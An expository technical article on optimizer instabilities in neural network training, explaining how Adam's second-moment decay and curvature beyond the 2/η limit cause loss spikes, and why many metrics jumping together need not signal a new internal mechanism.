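# Optimizer instabilities that make many training metrics jump at once

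## Why many metrics jumping at once is taken as evidence, and how one update can imitate it

An optimizer instability is a period in neural network training when the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network's weights, starts making updates that worsen the network's performance. The usual sign is a loss spike, in which the training error rises sharply and in most cases falls again. Other metrics, such as the size of the weights, accuracy on held-out examples and the curvature of the error surface, tend to jump within the same few steps. Many metrics can also jump at once when a network learns a new internal procedure for its task, so researchers often interpret simultaneous jumps as evidence that the network has reorganized itself. That is sometimes true, but all these metrics depend on the same weights, so a single oversized update can make them all jump.

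In this section, a metric is any number computed from the network during training, such as its error, its accuracy or the norm (overall length) of its weights. A mechanism is the internal computation by which the network produces its outputs. Researchers get evidence about a mechanism by intervening on the network's parts, for instance by switching off a component to see what fails. A simultaneous jump is a large change in several metrics within the same short window of training steps.

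### How training moves the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. The loss is a single number that measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the desired outputs, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The gradient g lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is a small constant called the learning rate.

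For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually the cross-entropy. The network gives every class (or every possible next word fragment, called a token) a score, its logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. For three classes with logits 2, 0 and 0, where the first is correct, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.24. The gradient on each logit is its probability minus its target. In this example the gradients are −0.21, 0.11 and 0.11, which add to zero apart from rounding. In exact arithmetic the loss never reaches zero, so even a network that classifies every training example correctly can still lower it by raising the correct logits.

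Many training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated this shrinkage from the gradient of the loss. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, each weight loses 0.1% of its value per step.

### Four measures that moved together

The best-known argument from a simultaneous jump concerns transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns: if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through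 training and found four changes in one early window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens:

- The models became much better at using context. The loss on the 500th token of a text had been less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats below, which amounts to a probability roughly one and a half times as high for the correct token.
- Attention heads began to score highly on a prefix-matching test, which measures whether a head looks back to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one.
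- The training loss fell more steeply for a while than it did before or after.
- The models' trajectory turned sharply in a two-dimensional summary of their losses on 10,000 individual tokens.

One-layer transformers showed none of this. They cannot form induction heads, since the circuit needs one head to feed another in a later layer.

Olsson and colleagues called it "highly improbable" that the rise in context use and the appearance of induction heads would coincide in so many models by chance, and considered a causal link the simplest explanation. They cautioned that they had as few as 15 training snapshots for the large models, and that any changes between two snapshots look simultaneous. They also allowed for a "shared latent variable". The models may have first learned to combine layers at that point, which would have made induction heads possible along with much else. They checked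 that no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay fell in the window, but this doesn't rule out an instability that builds up under constant settings.

Agreement across the 34 models is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Olsson and colleagues note that all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, except in the experiments that varied the dataset. But the transition also appeared when they trained some of the small models on different data.

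The case for induction heads does not depend on timing, because experiments also support it. In one experiment, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key (the vector by which other positions find it) with the key of the token before. This gives a single layer what it needs for induction. With this change, one-layer models did develop context use, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also removed heads from small models at test time. In models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the context use. They did not run this test on their largest models. More recently, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on a synthetic prediction task without their induction heads,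 while removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) still described the match in timing between induction heads and the change in the loss as an "interesting coincidence".

Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, can be read the same way. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the division table modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly moved before step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to catch up. That run used no weight decay. On another task, adding weight decay let the network learn from less than half the data it needed with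 most other changes to training.

A rise that late and sudden looks as if the network has learned a new procedure. But in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found that without explicit regularization, it came almost exclusively with slingshots. These are late-training cycles in which the weight norm grows rapidly, the loss spikes and the norm then plateaus. The network's internal features changed quickly at the same moments, which they took to suggest that its internal representation was updating.

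### The premise of independence

Suppose each of four metrics has a one-in-twenty chance of jumping in a given window. If the metrics are independent, all four jump together once in 160,000 windows, so seeing it happen is a good reason to look for a deeper cause. If one event moves all four, they jump together as often as that event occurs, which may be once in twenty windows. The inference therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that each metric adds separate evidence.

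That assumption is doubtful even without considering the optimizer. Three of the four measures in the induction-head study are computed from the same per-token losses: one averages them, one subtracts those at one position from those at another, and one projects them onto two axes. The fourth, the prefix-matching score, is computed from attention patterns.

Ruling out chance does not show which common cause made the metrics jump. A new mechanism would move many metrics together, and so would an unusually large optimizer step. If both explanations predict the simultaneous jump about equally well, the jump gives little reason to favor one over the other, however many metrics are involved.

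### How Adam sets the size of a step

Most of the relevant cases involve Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v, the second-moment estimate):

```
mₜ   = β₁·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)·gₜ
vₜ   = β₂·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)·gₜ²
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)
```

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which hardly changes them late in training. The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. AdamW, the version with Loshchilov and Hutter's separate weight decay, also subtracts ηλθ at each step, where λ is the decay coefficient.

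If a weight's gradient holds steady at any value well above ε, m and √v both settle at the gradient's size, so the weight moves by η per step whether the gradient is 1 or 0.0001. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero but v does not, so the steps are small. The constant ε prevents division by zero and also limits the amplification, because the step shrinks in proportion to m once √v is far below ε.

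With the default settings, m reflects roughly the last ten steps and v roughly the last thousand. This difference matters when gradients fade for a long stretch and then return, because v has shrunk and the returning gradient is divided by a small number. Kingma and Ba worked out the extreme case, in which the gradient was zero at every earlier step. The step is then (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate η, or about 3.2η at the defaults. Their equations permit larger steps, although they gave this as an upper bound. If the new gradient keeps its size and sign, m rises faster than √v, and the step peaks at about 6.6η after a dozen updates.

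Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, measured a return of this kind during a slingshot. Before the loss spike, the average update in the network's last layer was around 10⁻⁵ per weight. At the spike, the updates clustered at +4 × 10⁻⁴ and −4 × 10⁻⁴, a rise of more than 40-fold. The predictions became almost random, and the loss returned to the level of guessing. Adam's formulas give about the same figure. In a calculation where Liu and colleagues set the learning rate η to 0.001, with β₂ = 0.95 and the default ε, a gradient that goes from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in one step produces an update of 0.4η. The destructive update was therefore smaller than the full step of η that Adam takes when a gradient holds steady well above ε. It was large only relative to the updates just before it, so a check for steps above the learning rate would have missed it.

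### One update, many metrics

Let M be any metric that varies smoothly with the weights, and let Δθ be the change that one update makes to them. To first order, the metric changes by

```
ΔM ≈ ∇M · Δθ
```

where ∇M is the gradient of that metric, meaning the list of its sensitivities to each weight. Ten metrics have ten different gradients, so they respond by different amounts and in different directions. The factor Δθ is common to all ten. If an update keeps its direction and grows 40-fold, each of the ten changes grows 40-fold as well. A weight norm that normally drifts by 0.1% per step moves by 4%, and the other nine metrics depart from their own usual drift by the same factor at the same step. The plot shows ten jumps, and there was one event.

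In real spikes, the oversized update seldom points in the same direction as the ordinary ones, so the factor differs from metric to metric, and a metric whose gradient is perpendicular to the update doesn't change at first order. The first-order approximation also becomes inaccurate for large steps. For the loss, the next term in the expansion is ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and this term grows with the square of the step length. If an ordinary step lowers the loss by 0.0010 through the slope and raises it by 0.0001 through the curvature, the net fall is 0.0009. At 40 times the length, the slope lowers the loss by 0.04 and the curvature raises it by 0.16, so the loss rises by 0.12 even though the ordinary step in the same direction lowered it. First-order reasoning can therefore explain why the metrics move together, but not predict how far the loss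 rises when a network's predictions become no better than guessing.

Still, a simultaneous jump isn't evidence against a change of mechanism, because everything a network learns comes through updates to shared weights, and those updates also move many metrics. The length of the jump gives a hint about whether it reflects a change of mechanism or an instability. The induction-head window spans about 2.5 billion tokens, far too many for a single update, whereas a spike can begin in one step. But a handful of snapshots is too few to tell the two apart.

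### Same predictions, different weights

Metrics can even jump while the network goes on computing exactly the same function. The simplest case uses a ReLU unit, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let the unit have incoming weights 0.3 and −0.4, no bias, and one outgoing weight of 2. For the inputs 2 and 1 the weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the unit contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the output. Now multiply the incoming weights by 10 and the outgoing weight by 0.1:

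| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of incoming weights | 0.5 | 5 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Norm of all three weights | 2.06 | 5.00 |
| Activation of the unit | 0.2 | 2 |
| Curvature of a squared-error loss along the outgoing weight | 0.04 | 4 |
| Contribution to the output | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row holds for every input, because scaling a ReLU's weighted sum by a positive number scales its output by that number, and the outgoing weight cancels the scaling. This is a function-preserving change, so norms and other metrics differ but every prediction stays the same. Measuring feature change doesn't rule out such a case. Thilak and colleagues measured it as the size of the change in the features divided by their previous size, and by that measure this unit changes by 900%.

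An optimizer is unlikely to carry out this exact rescaling in one step, but similar changes do occur in practice. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes networks that apply LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, just before the output. Growth of the weights in front of the LayerNorm leaves the logits unchanged but affects later training, so two networks with identical predictions can differ after the next update. An update of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one, so the growth works like a cut in the learning rate. In the ReLU unit, the rescaling instead makes the output more sensitive to changes in the outgoing weight. Adding 0.01 to that weight would have changed the output by 0.002 before the rescaling and changes it by 0.02 afterwards.

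### Origin and consequence

Each case therefore raises two questions, and the answer to one does not settle the other. The first is where the instability came from. Three kinds of origin recur:

- **Curvature.** The step is too long for the local shape of the loss. Gradient descent, for example, becomes unstable once the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, exceeds 2/η.
- **The optimizer's memory.** Adam's v reflects old gradients and can go on shrinking while the current ones grow. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced spikes this way on a loss whose curvature never changes.
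- **Rounding.** Computers keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves 1, and an error of that size in the softmax can turn a small gradient into exactly zero.

These causes can act in sequence. Liu and colleagues eliminated slingshots by computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, and also by raising ε to 10⁻⁵, which limits how far Adam can amplify a returning gradient. Rounding starts the instability, and Adam's running averages enlarge it. Naming a single origin is a little misleading in such a case, and it is more useful to identify the cause whose removal prevents the spike.

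The second question is what lasting change, if any, the instability caused. After a passing excursion, the metrics return to their earlier values and the network computes what it did before. A function-preserving change alters the weights but not the predictions. When the function changes, some predictions differ, but the network may still use the same method. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 1.5 makes it more confident without changing how it solves the task. When the mechanism changes, different parts of the network perform the computation, or the same parts perform it differently.

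The same spike can look temporary in one metric and lasting in another. After the spikes that Liu and colleagues studied, the size of the logits quickly returned to its earlier level, but the weight norms stayed roughly where the spike had left them, so someone who tracked only the logits would have reported a temporary change.

Spikes caused by rounding errors can affect test accuracy, as the two best-documented cases show. On modular division, Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy step upwards with each spike until it reached 100%. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, Barron and colleagues compared the standard loss with a version that avoids the rounding error. Both runs climbed to 61% test accuracy, then a single spike dropped the standard run to 23% while the corrected run continued to 85%. When a rounding error enters the gradient, the optimizer adds the resulting step to the weights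 and training continues from there, with no later procedure for undoing steps caused by errors.

Conversely, an instability that comes from the real curvature of the loss, without any rounding error, may leave no trace once the oscillation dies down. In both rounding cases, the accuracy figures show only that the model's function changed. Finding out whether the mechanism also changed would require interventions like those that linked induction heads to context use.

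## Loss spikes when Adam minimizes a one-parameter quadratic

Adam can produce a loss spike even in a model with no internal parts to reorganize. Bai and colleagues showed this with a single weight θ and the loss L(θ) = ½θ², whose gradient is θ and whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, at β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 and learning rates far below 2, the loss falls steadily for a long time and then jumps to a much higher level.

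Several metrics jump together when the loss spikes. If θ grows tenfold, the gradient and the weight norm also grow tenfold, and the loss grows a hundredfold. The updates grow too. The model is a single number, so it has no internal mechanism whose change could cause the spike. The curvature is always 1, so the shape of the loss can't be the cause either. That leaves Adam's running averages, m and v, as the cause.

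Bai and colleagues found that the spike began at nearly the same value of η/√v, about 38, across learning rates. This suggests that v plays a role in the spike.

### Where the limit of 38 comes from

The derivation treats v as frozen. With β₂ close to 1, v changes little over a few steps, so the factor α = η/(√v + ε) is almost constant. On a parabola with curvature λ (here λ = 1), and ignoring the start-up corrections, Adam then follows two linear equations:

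```
mₜ   = β₁·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)·λ·θₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α·mₜ
```

The previous update gives α·mₜ₋₁ = θₜ₋₁ − θₜ. Substituting this removes m:

```
θₜ₊₁ = [(1 + β₁) − α(1 − β₁)λ]·θₜ − β₁·θₜ₋₁
```

Now suppose that each step multiplies θ by some factor r. The equation becomes a quadratic in r, and θ dies out only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. As α grows, stability ends when one root reaches −1, so that every step carries the weight to its mirror image on the other side of the minimum. Setting r = −1 gives the limit:

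```
α·λ = 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)
```

Without momentum (β₁ = 0) the limit is 2, as for gradient descent. With β₁ = 0.9 it is 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38. Momentum raises the limit because it averages gradients that point in opposite directions. If the gradient flips sign at every step, m settles at (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of the gradient's size, which is one nineteenth for β₁ = 0.9. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same factor for how much momentum shrinks Adam's steady oscillation on a parabola.

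At a learning rate of 0.001, the ratio by which Adam multiplies m reaches 38 when √v falls to 0.001/38, or about 0.000026. Making the learning rate ten times smaller only lowers the √v at which Adam becomes unstable by the same factor. Gradually lowering the learning rate doesn't reliably help either. Bai and colleagues proved, for β₁ = 0, that if the learning rate shrinks as a power of the step count (with an exponent between 0 and −1) and β₂ is close enough to 1, Adam must violate the stability condition at some point.

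In a network, every weight has its own v, and the Hessian H takes the place of λ. Dividing each row of H by the corresponding weight's √v + ε gives the preconditioned Hessian. Adam is locally unstable when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. Bai and colleagues divide the matrix by 19 and compare its largest eigenvalue with 2/η, which is the same test. A fall in v can therefore push the eigenvalue past the limit even while H stays constant.

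### Why v keeps falling after the gradient starts to grow

When θ begins to overshoot, the gradient g grows, which should raise v and correct the overshoot by shortening Adam's step. In the spiking runs this happens late, because v rises only once g² exceeds v.

When the ratio reaches the limit, g² is usually far smaller than v. Itin (2026) calculated in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* that, at β₁ = 0.9, the weight in the frozen system shrinks by about 5% per step over nearly the whole stable range, regardless of step size. The squared gradient therefore shrinks by about 10% per step, while v can shrink by at most 1% per step when β₂ = 0.99. As a result, g² falls further below v for as long as the calm phase lasts, and v can't rise again until g² exceeds it.

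Until then v decays by the factor β₂ at every step, regardless of the current gradient. Bai and colleagues call this decoupling. They divide a spike into five stages, which one of their runs on the parabola illustrates:

1. **Stable loss decrease.** The weight and the loss shrink steadily.
2. **Decay of v.** The gradients are now so small that v mostly reflects its own past. It falls, and η/√v climbs.
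3. **Spike onset.** At step 782 the ratio passes the limit. The weight overshoots the minimum by more each time, but √v continues to fall by about 0.5% per step, which is the rate that β₂ = 0.99 implies.
4. **Growth of v.** At step 845 the gradient is finally large enough to push v up, and the ratio starts to come down.
5. **Loss decrease.** With the ratio back under the limit, the loss falls again, and the cycle can restart.

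Between steps 782 and 845, √v decays by 0.5% per step, or about 27% in total. That would put the preconditioned curvature about 37% above the limit just before v began to rise.

Bai and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs on the parabola when β₁ = 0 and β₂ is high enough for the starting point. Setting β₁ = 0 removes momentum, which makes the proof easier to follow because each step just multiplies θ by 1 − η/√v. At a learning rate of 0.001, the limit is √v = 0.0005, below which the magnitude of θ grows. If √v falls to 0.0004, the factor is −1.5, so θ changes sign and its magnitude grows by half at every step. It can't grow forever, because a large enough θ eventually raises v.

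### Brief and sustained overshoots

Crossing the limit need not cause a spike. The weight's growth depends on how far past the limit the optimizer goes and for how long. By Itin's figures for β₁ = 0.9, the weight grows by about a sixth per step at 1% above the limit and by about 77% per step at 10% above it. Five steps at 1% above roughly double the weight, which would look like noise on most loss curves, while twenty steps at 10% above multiply it by about 90,000.

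Bai and colleagues produced the milder behavior by setting β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5. Half of v then comes from the latest gradient, so any growth in the gradient shortens the next step. The preconditioned curvature stays near the limit, and the loss oscillates without a large spike. If β₁ = β₂ = 0, neither average keeps past gradients, so Adam uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by η per step. It still bounces around the minimum, but the step can't grow.

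A long calm phase can also delay the visible spike. In Itin's analysis, the weight has to regrow by as much as it shrank before the curvature crossed the limit. If the ratio of curvature to limit rises slowly from one half, the weight returns to its starting size only when the curvature is 8% above the limit. Noise removes this dependence on the calm phase, because random gradients keep the weight from shrinking so far.

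Fong and Yang (2026) proved in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that the feedback through v works in the long run. They studied a loss that curves in only one direction, which again reduces Adam to one weight. Without momentum, the preconditioned curvature can't stay below the limit or above it by any fixed margin forever, and they give explicit bounds on how many steps it can spend on each side. These bounds don't limit how far the loss can rise in the meantime, so they allow both oscillations and spikes. Exactly at the limit, the weight can alternate forever between two mirror-image values.

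Fong and Yang also found that, with momentum, the frozen-v calculation can be wrong for particular trajectories. The weight can keep shrinking above the limit if the momentum and position are misaligned in a certain way, and a four-step cycle can persist forever below it. Their construction for such cycles requires ε = 0 and β₂ ≤ β₁², which is 0.81 at β₁ = 0.9, so it doesn't cover common settings. Bai and colleagues justify freezing v by arguing that it changes much more slowly than the gradient. That is reasonable at β₂ = 0.999, where v can shrink by at most 0.1% per step, but less so in their own oscillating example, where β₂ = 0.5.

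### Which curvature predicts a spike in a network

In a network with many weights, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian describes only the most unstable direction. If the gradient has only a small component in that direction, the loss can keep falling along the others. Fong and Yang give an extreme example with two weights, one of which always has zero gradient. That weight's v decays toward zero, so its preconditioned curvature climbs far above the stability limit, but the weight never moves.

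Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the gradient:

```
λ_grad = gᵀĤg / ‖g‖²
```

Here Ĥ is the preconditioned Hessian with the momentum factor included, and the limit is 2/η. For plain gradient descent, the corresponding condition is exact if one averages the Hessian over the step. The loss then rises if and only if the curvature along the gradient exceeds 2/η. For Adam, the formula is an approximation, and the evidence for it is empirical.

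In a two-layer network trained to fit a sum of two sine waves, the largest eigenvalue exceeded the limit at 10 time steps, but the loss spiked only 7 times, each time when λ_grad was also above the limit. In a second small network, trained to fit a function of 50 variables, the largest eigenvalue crossed the limit at epoch 179, but the spike didn't begin until λ_grad crossed it at epoch 184. The curvature along Adam's update crossed the limit later, when the loss was already rising, because momentum takes time to follow the gradient.

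Fong and Yang use a similar measure, active curvature, which also depends on the gradient's direction but weights the directions differently. In a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, the largest eigenvalue could stay well above the limit, particularly without momentum, while the active curvature stayed close to it for most of training. In networks as large as the language model GPT-2 medium, they also saw consecutive gradients point in nearly opposite directions for long stretches while the loss kept falling smoothly. A network can therefore stay at the limit for a long time without a loss spike, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every crossing would produce far too many false alarms.

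### Spikes in language models

Researchers had connected Adam's v with spikes in large models before this. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023), a team at Meta reported prominent spikes in a language model with 546 billion parameters, moderate instabilities in one with 65 billion, and no explosive instabilities in those with 7 and 30 billion. The developers of PaLM, an earlier model, had dealt with spikes by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps back and skipping a few hundred batches. The same batches caused no spike when the developers used them later, so the data alone didn't cause the spikes.

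Molybog and colleagues found that the instability in the 546-billion-parameter model began in the early layers. Gradients there had become tiny, falling below ε = 10⁻⁸ in four layers, and v had shrunk with them. When v is that small, ε dominates the denominator and the updates are close to zero. Then an unusual batch brings a gradient well above ε, the updates jump to nearly the full learning rate, and the next gradient is larger still. In the spikes they plotted, the early layers' gradients grew one step before the loss did. Most spikes subsided within about a dozen steps. The team blamed Adam because it was the only element all the large runs shared, but acknowledged that they had not tried another optimizer in a similar setup.

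Bai and colleagues tested their account on two transformers. One had about 10 million parameters and was trained on a synthetic reasoning task in batches of 2,048 sequences. Its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the token embeddings and for part of the attention layers decayed by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999. This is strong evidence of decoupling, because there would be no reason to expect that particular rate if v were still following the gradients.

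Random batches made λ_grad too noisy to use directly, so Bai and colleagues took the smallest of its values at the previous, current and next steps. That score exceeded the limit at all seven spikes and nowhere else. This confirms that sustained overshoots matter, but the score is weaker as a forecast than it sounds because it uses the next step's value. The other transformer had 187 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Bai and colleagues show one of its spikes in detail, and there too λ_grad passed the limit after the gradients in some layers had faded.

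The interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations. Retraining the 10-million-parameter model with β₂ = 0.9 reduced its spikes, and each reduction of β₂ made spikes rarer in the larger model. In the network with 50 inputs, raising ε to 0.1 at the onset of a spike eliminated it. On the parabola, at a learning rate of 0.001, any ε above 0.000026 keeps the ratio below 38, however far v decays. But for weights whose √v is much smaller than ε, Adam divides the gradients by nearly the same number, so it no longer adapts the step size to each weight.

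These experiments identify a falling v as a cause of the spikes, but v can fall for several reasons. A layer's gradients may shrink because it has learned its features, or rounding may turn small gradients into zeros. Lowering β₂ or raising ε would reduce the spikes in either case, so trying either change doesn't show why v fell.

### Sharper regions or a smaller v

An older explanation of loss spikes, proposed by Li, Xu and Zhang, is that regions of lower loss are also more sharply curved, so training becomes unstable as the loss falls. Bai and colleagues, who include two of those three researchers, call this the lower-loss-as-sharper hypothesis and present their own explanation as a different mechanism.

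If sharper regions cause the spike, the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian should rise beforehand, but if v causes it, that eigenvalue can stay level while the preconditioned one rises. In the network with 50 inputs, the ordinary eigenvalue leveled off early and the preconditioned one kept rising. In two small image classifiers, the ordinary eigenvalue stayed below 2/η throughout, even as the preconditioned one crossed the limit and the loss spiked. The parabola has constant curvature, so increasing sharpness can't cause its spikes. It shows that a decaying v is enough to cause a spike, but not that every spike has this cause. Bai and colleagues expect both causes to act together in large models and have no clean way to separate them.

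There is also evidence that the shape of the loss affects spiking in ways a parabola doesn't capture. In *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) trained models with many combinations of β₁ and β₂ and recorded which ones spiked. On the parabola, the boundary between runs that spike and runs that don't follows 1 − β₂ ≈ 15.6(1 − β₁)³·⁰⁷. In six small networks, 1 − β₂ was instead close to proportional to 1 − β₁ along the boundary. At β₁ = 0.9, their fits put the start of spiking at a β₂ of about 0.987 for the parabola and about 0.73 for a transformer learning modular division. A β₂ of 0.95 is therefore safe on the parabola but well inside the spiking region for the transformer. The Meta runs all used 0.95, and the largest ones spiked.

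Tang and colleagues trace the difference to the size of Adam's steps. Once a classifier is confident, its loss is almost flat very close to the minimum and rises steeply a little farther out. At one point shortly before a spike in the modular-division run, the loss grew roughly as the square of the distance near the minimum, but as the 11th power beyond a distance of about 10⁻⁶. A typical update covered 6 × 10⁻⁶, so ordinary steps already left the region that the Hessian describes. The flat region also shrank during training, so the shape of the loss landscape still plays some role. Tang and colleagues have not yet derived the boundary they see in networks and have only a formula fitted to simulations with one weight.

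Most of the measurements that support the limit come from training on the full dataset at every step. According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), results with a frozen preconditioner hold mainly in that setting or with very large batches. Smaller batches have a separate stochastic limit, and decreasing the batch size alone can make the local quadratic model diverge.

### The same trigger, different outcomes

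On the quadratic, the only lasting effect of a spike is a larger v, and θ heads back toward zero. In neural networks, the outcome is less predictable. Bai and colleagues trained transformers on 1,800 short sequences, tested them on 200 others, and sorted the spikes by what happened to the training and test losses afterwards. After some spikes, both losses went back to falling as before. In an overfitted model, the test loss dropped rapidly after the spike. After other spikes, the training loss recovered but the test loss stalled, and in the worst case neither recovered.

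Bai and colleagues show examples of all four outcomes, and λ_grad had passed the limit in each, so the trigger didn't predict which outcome would follow. They do not know what decides whether a spike helps or harms. They also define their categories by losses alone, so the categories can't be used to tell whether the mechanism changed.

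## Gradient descent beyond its stability limit: oscillations and catapults

Instabilities in plain gradient descent come from the curvature of the loss. The method keeps no running averages, so a decaying v can't make it spike as it can with Adam. If the learning rate is too large for the curvature, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the loss, the gradient and the network's outputs all swing together. In neural networks these swings usually stop growing on their own, sometimes after a large loss spike. Some have no lasting effect except different weights, while others seem to affect how well the network generalizes.

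### Why the limit is 2/η

Consider a loss with a single weight and constant curvature a. If e is the weight's distance from the minimum, the loss is ½ae² and the gradient is ae, so one step of gradient descent gives

```
eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − η·a·eₜ = (1 − ηa)·eₜ
```

The error shrinks only if the factor 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so a positive curvature a must be below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 10 makes the factor zero, and the weight reaches the minimum in one step. At 19 the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps across the minimum at each step but gets closer each time. At 21 it is −1.1, and the error grows by 10% per step. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it grows by 21% per step and about 117-fold in 25 steps, although the curvature is only 5% above the limit.

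With many weights, the same equation holds along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with that eigenvector's eigenvalue in place of a. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the limit of 2/η is 22.2, and the weights converge in both directions. At 0.11, the limit is 18.2, and the weights diverge in the sharper direction while converging in the flatter one. A single unstable direction among millions can therefore make the whole loss rise, which is why the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) matters. For Adam, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian replaces the sharpness, and the limit is 38/η instead of 2/η.

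### Training drifts toward the limit

Unlike a parabola's curvature, a network's sharpness changes as it trains. Cohen and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using every image at each step. At a learning rate low enough to stay stable, the sharpness rose through almost the entire run. They named this progressive sharpening but could not explain why it happens. In a convolutional network trained with near-infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228, so only a learning rate below about 0.0009 would have remained stable throughout. They found less sharpening in wide networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the sharpness falls again near the end of training, once the network's predictions are confident.

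At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reaches the limit during training. In the small network with a learning rate of 0.01, the limit was 200. Once the sharpness passed it, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a parabola. For about 215 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. On a parabola the loss would have kept rising, but here it came back down. It continued to fall over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above, a regime called the edge of stability.

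The sharpness at that plateau depends more on the learning rate than on anything the network has learned. In one run, Cohen and colleagues trained at the edge with a limit of 200, then cut the learning rate at step 6,000, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit. A researcher who tracked sharpness as a sign of reorganization would have seen it rise by half right after the learning rate changed. Staying below the edge is possible but slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a stable learning rate and 1,000 at a larger one.

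When training uses random batches instead of the full dataset, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly. According to Itin's summary, Andreyev and Beneventano later found that sharpness measured on the batches settles at the stability limit, while the full-dataset sharpness stays below it.

### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

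A parabola can't explain why the network doesn't diverge, because its curvature never responds to the motion. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, added the next term of the expansion. Let w̄ be the center of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction, S the sharpness and d the current displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced point is then approximately

```
∇L(w̄ + d·u) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + d·S·u + ½·d²·∇S
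```

Here ∇L(w̄) produces ordinary descent. The term d·S·u drives the weights back and forth, and it changes sign with d, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. The term ½·d²·∇S has the same sign on both sides because it depends on d². Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the weights toward lower sharpness on every swing. The multiplier on the sharpness gradient, d²/2, is 0.00005 for d = 0.01 and 0.005 for d = 0.1, so the effect is negligible while the oscillation is small but grows quickly as d increases.

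Damian and colleagues reduced the process to two quantities, the displacement d and the excess sharpness s = S − 2/η:

```
dₜ₊₁ = −(1 + η·sₜ)·dₜ
sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + η·(p − q·dₜ²/2)
```

The constant p measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and q is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. While d is tiny, s rises steadily by ηp per step. After s becomes positive, d grows, changing sign at every step. When the size of d passes √(2p/q), the sharpness starts to fall, and it keeps falling until s is negative. The oscillation then dies down and the sharpness begins to rise again. Over time, the sharpness traces a sawtooth, with slow rises and sudden drops. A change of variables turns the system into the predator-prey equations from ecology.

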